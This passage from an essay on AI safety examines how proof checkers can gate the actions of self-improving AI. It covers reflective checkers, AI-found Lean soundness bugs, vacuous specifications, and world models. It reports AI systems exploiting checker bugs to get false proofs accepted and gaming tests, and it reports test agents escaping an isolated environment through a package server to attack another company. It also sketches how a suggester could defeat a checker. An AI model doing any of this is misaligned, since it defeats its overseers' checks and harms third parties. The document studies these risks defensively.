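2. The user proves what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim. It states that whenever the new checker accepts a text as a proof of some formula, there is a fully detailed proof of the same formula that the original checker would accept.
3. The checker now in use tests the proof of the fidelity claim.
4. If the proof passes, the user can give the command "switch", and Milawa uses the new checker from then on.

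For example, the original checker has no rule for getting from "A or B" to "B or A". A proof has to introduce "not A or A" and then use another rule to combine it with "A or B". The second checker accepts this as one step, along with 25 other shortcuts. By the eleventh checker, a single step can run a series of proof-search programs.

Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, because the fidelity claim is only that if the new checker accepts φ, then □φ, not that φ is true. The step from □φ to relying on φ happens outside the logic, when Milawa starts to accept whatever the new checker accepts as a theorem.

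That step requires the designers to believe that whenever T proves that a proof exists, one does. Believing only that T is consistent is not enough. If T were PA plus "PA is inconsistent", for example, it would prove that every sentence has a T-proof. It would therefore prove the fidelity claim even for a checker that accepts any text, and after the switch the system would accept 0 = 1. Anyone who believes that T is sound already holds the required belief, and Davis and Myreen proved Milawa's logic sound in HOL4.

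They measured the benefit on one moderately difficult theorem about Milawa's own code. An attempt to build the proof for the first checker failed after taking up more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Some of the later checkers did much better:

| Checker | Size of proof (million memory cells) | Minutes to build | Minutes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 8,289 | 104 | 524 |
| 4th | 1,117 | 38 | 47 |
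| 7th | 222 | 13 | 31 |
| 9th | 129 | 3 | 7 |
| 11th | 27 | 0.1 | 3 |

The proof shrank by a factor of about 300 between the second checker and the eleventh, but justifying the second checker alone took 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes of proofs. The whole series took 13,563 theorems. Replaying the series takes five days on the Lisp system that Davis and Myreen verified for the purpose, about eight times as long as on a standard one.

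Harrison argued in 1995 that nobody had adequately demonstrated the practical value of this kind of reflection. According to Fallenstein and Kumar, he found no evidence that it had ever made an infeasible proof technique feasible, though it sometimes saved a lot of time. The failed attempt with Milawa's first checker looks like a counterexample, but some of the difficulty comes from Milawa's design, which uses a very simple logic and has to keep each proof in full. Davis and Myreen note that systems in the tradition of Edinburgh LCF can discard intermediate steps as they go, and that proofs in a richer logic are likely to be much shorter.

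A self-improving system could use Milawa's method to speed up its checker many times without anyone's permission. It would gain no new theorems, because the first checker could in principle accept every theorem that the eleventh accepts. The system would still reject any action that a successor could justify only with methods that go beyond T.

### Admitting a checker that accepts more

Fallenstein and Kumar propose a less strict test for that successor. Milawa requires a proof that the new checker accepts only what the old one could prove. Their test would require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, so the new checker could accept theorems the old one couldn't prove.

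The example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. The simple way to keep it safe is to require a proof that each update behaves safely until the next replacement, and to confirm that the update either leaves the replacement mechanism, including the checker, unchanged or removes it. But this rule blocks every update that improves the replacement mechanism.

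To recover those updates, Fallenstein and Kumar use a method they call model polymorphism. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it leads to, behaves safely for t updates. Let L(t) be the assumption that set theory contains t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The system installs v only if it receives a proof in HOL of this statement:

for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

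Fallenstein and Kumar's software can prove that if such a proof exists, then Safe(t, v) holds for every t for which L(t + 1) is true. Trusting the proof therefore requires one extra cardinal. The current version is safe for t + 1 updates if it behaves safely itself and everything it installs is safe for t updates. It therefore satisfies the same statement that v must satisfy, with t + 1 in place of t. The extra cardinal accounts for the extra update, and the same reasoning applies to v and its own successors.

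The designers still have to believe L(t) for every t. This follows if a Mahlo cardinal exists. That assumption is stronger than the existence of a single inaccessible cardinal, though it is not uncommon among set theorists. Someone who is comfortable with ZFC might reasonably hesitate to rely on it for an operating system.

The implementation also had problems that the theory had not predicted. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the most important ones came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets a theorem contain variables that stand for any type of object. Fallenstein and Kumar use one such variable for the universe of sets in which they interpret HOL, and the sentences they reflect on must not mention it. Putting the assumption about inaccessible cardinals directly into such a sentence breaks this rule, and the software then produces a theorem that can never be applied, because it requires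 the universe to be smaller than itself.

An outside reviewer for Open Philanthropy noted that the paper contains no case study. Self-updating programs motivate it, but Fallenstein and Kumar had not worked through an example of one, and the approach might fail at full scale in ways that are hard to foresee. They also seemed to have no program inside HOL that could check an actual proof, which a self-updating system would need. Two internal reviewers doubted that the underlying problem would matter for practical AI systems, which they expected to reason mostly by heuristics. Soares replied that a heuristic is unlikely to work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work.

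Soares agreed with the outside reviewer's overview. The follow-up project, which Kumar led, had been slow because HOL needed further development. Soares wrote that the project was meant to encourage people who work on verification to make tools that can handle systems that change, and was never meant to build AI systems out of theorem provers.

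## What the checker and its specification must be trusted for

A builder that checks every action does not need to trust its successor, but it must trust other things, which together make up the trusted base. It can rely on an accepted action being acceptable only if the axioms are sound, the checker's code is correct, the specification means what its writers intended, the model of the world is accurate, and the machine executes only the actions the checker accepts.

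Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, give a similar list for proofs that a computer system is safe. They point out that many proofs can share the same axioms, checker and basic definitions, so a mistake in these has many chances to be found. But whether a model fits the deployed system has to be checked anew each time.

### Axioms that arrive with the proof

The designers already have to believe that T is sound. Proof assistants add a more mundane risk because they let users declare new axioms. If a file declares "this action is safe" as an axiom, proving that the action is safe takes one line. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, therefore recommend forbidding axioms in submitted files and checking which axioms each proof uses.

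Some shortcuts add an axiom less visibly. Lean's native_decide command compiles and runs a program to decide whether a statement is true, then adds the result as an axiom. The trusted base then includes the whole compiler, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of False, Lean's name for a contradiction. The comparator tool guards against this by accepting only a short list of axioms and disallowing native_decide.

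### Why the checker should be small

Like Edinburgh LCF and Rocq, Lean has a small trusted kernel, so an auditor can concentrate on that part. Other programmers can also write their own kernels, though reimplementing all of Lean would be impractical. Lean (2026) lists three kernels besides the official one, two written in Rust and one in Lean itself, and hosts a site where anyone can submit another.

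A very small checker needs long proofs, as the failed attempt with Milawa's first checker showed. Lean's kernel does more work in each step. It handles definitions of new data types, calculates with large numbers and stores the results of earlier comparisons to save time. Several of the bugs found in 2026 were in these features.

### Bugs in Lean's kernel

A soundness bug lets someone prove False, and any statement follows from False. Patrick Hulin found one in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July 2026. According to Lean's release notes (2026), exploiting it requires a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was safe because it runs submitted code in a sandbox and takes out only the finished proof.

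Three days later Ramana Kumar, Fallenstein's co-author on reflection in HOL, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1.) Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did a recent version of nanoda, an independent checker. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, explained why in a postmortem that skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When processing certain data types, Lean's kernel dropped unused parameters without checking them. Nanoda checked them but had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of False, and the developers posted a fix an hour after the report. According to Lean's notes on that release (2026), proofs exploiting this bug could also get past comparator.

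In September the developers closed three more routes to False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. Lean's September notes (2026) describe them:

- The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal sometimes misses an equality. It could accept that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to see that A equals C. The kernel's memory of past results put all three in one group, so its answer depended on what it had compared before. Nanoda rejects the two known exploits.
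- The kernel sometimes failed to recognise that it couldn't tell whether an expression was a proposition, and skipped a safety check as a result. Nanoda accepted the bogus proof too.
- On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could overflow a counter that tracks whether data is still in use. The kernel then used memory it had already released. Checkers that don't run on Lean's own runtime system were unaffected.

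Errors outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 displays as correct because of an error in a function that cuts up strings. The company found the error while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

AI systems have benefited from such errors without being asked to look for them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model, relied on a bug in Lean's apply? command. The command could report success even though no theorem had passed the kernel's normal check. De Moura expects more such cases. He said of the false Collatz proof that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

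A second checker helps, since Kumar's proof needed two separate bugs. But the checkers are not fully independent. Lean4lean, the kernel written in Lean, copied the official kernel's treatment of data types and had the same bug. Proving a checker correct is a stronger defence. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) proves parts of that kernel correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two Lean users, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Max, who bets that one will, argues that training a model against any test teaches it to cheat. Thomas also expects cheating, but thinks people will catch it because they can inspect a finished proof in so many ways. For example, writing out the bad definition in Kumar's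 proof as ordinary source code produces an error.

Thomas may well be right about mathematics, where a false theorem does little harm in two days. But if an agent acts as soon as the checker accepts a proof, a wrongly accepted proof could do harm immediately.

### Agents that rewrite themselves around a fixed checker

Li, Wu and colleagues (*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, 2026) built a system much like the one Weaver suggested, in which a machine can rewrite its proof-finding methods but not its checker. Their system is based on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its agents can edit their own prompts, tools and search methods, as well as the procedure that makes the edits, but a fixed program, the runtime, handles checking and scoring.

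For each task, the runtime gives an agent a theorem to prove. The agent returns a claim about whether it succeeded, a proof, and a record of the lemmas and subgoals it used. Li and colleagues list six safeguards against false successes:

1. The runtime ignores the agent's claim and checks the returned proof against the original theorem.
2. It rejects proofs that contain top-level Lean commands, which an agent could use to substitute a different theorem.
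3. It marks a lemma in the record as solved only if Lean accepts the evidence for that lemma.
4. It reverts or rejects any change to its own files or the checker's settings, and logs the attempt.
5. It runs the agent's code in a separate process, on a copy of the agent's files.
6. It rejects sorry and admit, the words that stand in for a missing proof in Lean.

One agent crashed on nearly every task after it wrote a search tool that tried to start another process, which the runtime forbids.

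The tasks change as the agents improve. After each generation, if the best agent has solved more than 30 per cent of the 76 current tasks, the system retires up to six tasks that every agent in that generation solved. The replacements come from the same difficulty level, or from the next level once the best agent has solved 70 per cent of the current one. To keep scores comparable, the system runs the best agent again on the new tasks. If its success rate drops from 40 to 32 per cent, for example, later scores are multiplied by 1.25.

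The starting agent, which made a single attempt at each proof, solved 31 of 244 separate test problems (12.7 per cent). After 15 generations, the best agent solved 110 (45.1 per cent), while the best agent from a run with unchanging tasks solved 78 (32.0 per cent). Most of the successful changes were simple, such as feeding Lean's error messages into another attempt and checking that cited lemmas existed. More ambitious agents that planned lemmas first and assembled them afterwards did worse. A proof system designed by people, using a different language model, solves 99.2 per cent of the same problems.

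The comparison between the two runs is weak evidence that changing the tasks helps. Li and colleagues did each run only once. They also tested nine agents from the run with changing tasks but only two from the other, which gave the changing-task run more chances at a high score. The protection against false reports doesn't depend on that comparison.

The system does depend on Lean. The experiments used version 4.30.0, which predates all the fixes described above. Some agents also learned to try native_decide early, and the listed safeguards don't forbid it, so the compiler was probably part of the trusted base. Nobody reports that an agent exploited this. But the system keeps whatever raises the score, so an agent that found a soundness bug by chance would have had a large advantage.

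The checker also verifies only the agents' theorems. The system accepts a rewritten agent based on test scores, without a proof that the new agent is better or safe. That is reasonable for agents whose only output is a proof, because a bad proof fails the check, but test scores wouldn't be enough for an agent that also sends payments.

### A valid proof of the wrong property

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose formal specification accepts any answer that is at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, and the proof is valid because 0 is at least 0. Given 5, 3 and 7, however, the program returns 0 instead of 7.

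Other errors are harder to see. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0. A specification that requires the balance minus the payment to be at least 0 appears to ban overdrafts, but if both amounts are natural numbers, every payment satisfies it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for errors like this in 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems. Their tools flagged 4,833 possible faults and certified 398 of them, though many of the problems appear in more than one version.

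How often AI systems write faulty specifications depends on the task. Vempaty and colleagues had a model write specifications, programs and proofs for two sets of programming problems. Among the programs whose proofs passed, 11.5 per cent in one set and 14.8 per cent in the other failed hidden tests, most likely because the specification was faulty. In a small manual sample of successful results, *A benchmark for vericoding* classed about 9 per cent of the specifications as too weak and another 15 per cent as poor translations. When a specification was weak, models sometimes gave a solution as trivial as returning 0.

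*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common cause was that a student's mistake, such as multiplying matrices of the wrong sizes, kept the Lean version from compiling, so the system fixed the mistake. This is the worst kind of error for a builder, because the checker then receives a corrected version of a bad proposal instead of the proposal itself.

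AI-written formal statements seem to be more accurate when the source material is careful. For *M2F* (2026), a human expert compared AI-written Lean statements with the textbook passages they came from, and none of the statements used as proof targets needed correcting.

AI review catches some errors in specifications but not all. In *AI4SLT* (2026), three false statements survived several rounds of AI review before a person found counterexamples. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports that an AI judge missed 26 per cent of the specifications that test cases had shown to be faulty. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) does better by testing what a formal statement implies and what implies it. This method caught 89.6 per cent of the faulty statements in the paper's benchmark and wrongly flagged 3.0 per cent of the good ones. If 15 per cent of an agent's specifications were faulty and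 the method worked equally well on them, about 2 per cent of those that passed would be faulty. For an agent with 870 accepted proposals a day, that is about 16 actions a day with a valid proof of the wrong property.

The designers can avoid most of this risk by writing the specification themselves and using it for every action. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the target theorem always has the same form, and only the observation and the action change. People can then spend months on one definition. But a single definition of acceptable behaviour for every kind of action is hard to write, and each later proposal gives the suggester another chance to find a gap in it.

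### Guaranteed safe AI and the model of the world

A specification about the world also needs a description of how the world works. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others made this description a central part of a proposal called *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
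- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

The proof may also show that the probability of harm is below some limit, instead of ruling harm out. For a car, the world model could include the braking formula and the possible road conditions, and the specification could forbid collisions.

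Andrew Dickson published one of the main criticisms later that year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, so a strong guarantee about the physical world would need a very detailed model and very accurate measurements. Nobody has these for the dangers that worry people most, such as an AI designing a new virus. Dickson did not expect better AI to supply them soon.

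Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann mainly argued that the guarantees were always relative to a world model and were never supposed to give certainty about the world. On this view, a useful model can be limited to a particular task and can allow for what its makers don't know.

This answers the objection that the proposal promises too much, but the guarantee may still be weak. The chance of harm is at most the chance of harm if the model is right, plus the chance that the model is wrong. If a proof limits the chance of harm under the model to one in a million, but the model has a one in a hundred chance of being wrong, the total can still be about one in a hundred, and a better proof won't reduce it. Searching for actions also makes errors in the model more dangerous. A suggester that tries thousands of plans may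 settle on one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

A more cautious model reduces the chance of error but rules out more actions. If the model for the braking car always allows for ice, the proof holds on any road with at least as much grip as ice. But the car must then always keep six times as much clear road ahead as it needs on a good surface.

As of 2026, the verifier is the most advanced of the three components, since AI systems can now write many of the proofs. World models are much less developed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them as a research goal and calls them hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still describes formally verifiable learned models as a vision, though it cites early work on models with measurable error. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World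 Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions don't make a model safe to act on. An error in what the system observes, remembers or plans can still lead to a harmful decision.

The Singapore document also describes making the AI itself easier to verify by having it write out what it has learned as an ordinary program with a proof. This works only for some kinds of knowledge. For example, a physicist can write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise their own mother.

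### Making the verdict control the action

The checker's verdict is useless if the successor can act without it, even when the verdict is correct. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on hacking tasks in an isolated test environment. The agents got out through the server that supplied software packages, the one component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but Kang and Kim note that those tests treated the package server only as a way to fetch packages, when it could also send requests to other machines. A safety proof that made the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

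The designers therefore have to find every route the successor can use to affect the outside world and put the checker on each one. This is easier for a machine with two registers than for an agent with a network connection.

The checker's hardware can also fail. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring cells. A suggester that shares a computer with the checker could in principle use this to change a rejection into an acceptance, even if neither program has a flaw. Running the checker on a separate machine prevents this attack. Requiring two different machines to agree also protects against random faults.

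### What general approval would share

A proof for general approval also needs sound axioms, a correct checker, the right specification and an adequate world model. The specification and world model are harder to provide than for a single action, because they have to cover everything the successor will ever do. With per-action checking, the designers can correct a specification or replace a faulty kernel between actions, as long as the first mistake wasn't catastrophic. They may not be able to do so once an independent successor is running.

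The weaknesses specific to per-action checking come mostly from repetition, because every proposal is another chance to attack the checker. If each proposal has an independent one-in-a-million chance of exploiting a bug, an agent that makes 1,000 proposals a day has about a 31 per cent chance of at least one false acceptance within a year. General approval exposes the builder's checker to only one proof, although that proof may be very long and a clever suggester may have written it.

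Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up. If the specification allows any transfer below $100, a successor can empty an account with a thousand acceptable transfers. To prevent this, the specification has to make approval depend on earlier actions, for example by limiting the daily total, and the checker then needs a reliable record of those actions. General approval doesn't have this problem if its specification covers the successor's whole run.

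The checker must also stay in control of the successor's actions for as long as the successor runs. Any new tool, network connection or software update may let the successor act without being checked, so the designers have to look for ways around the checker again after each change.
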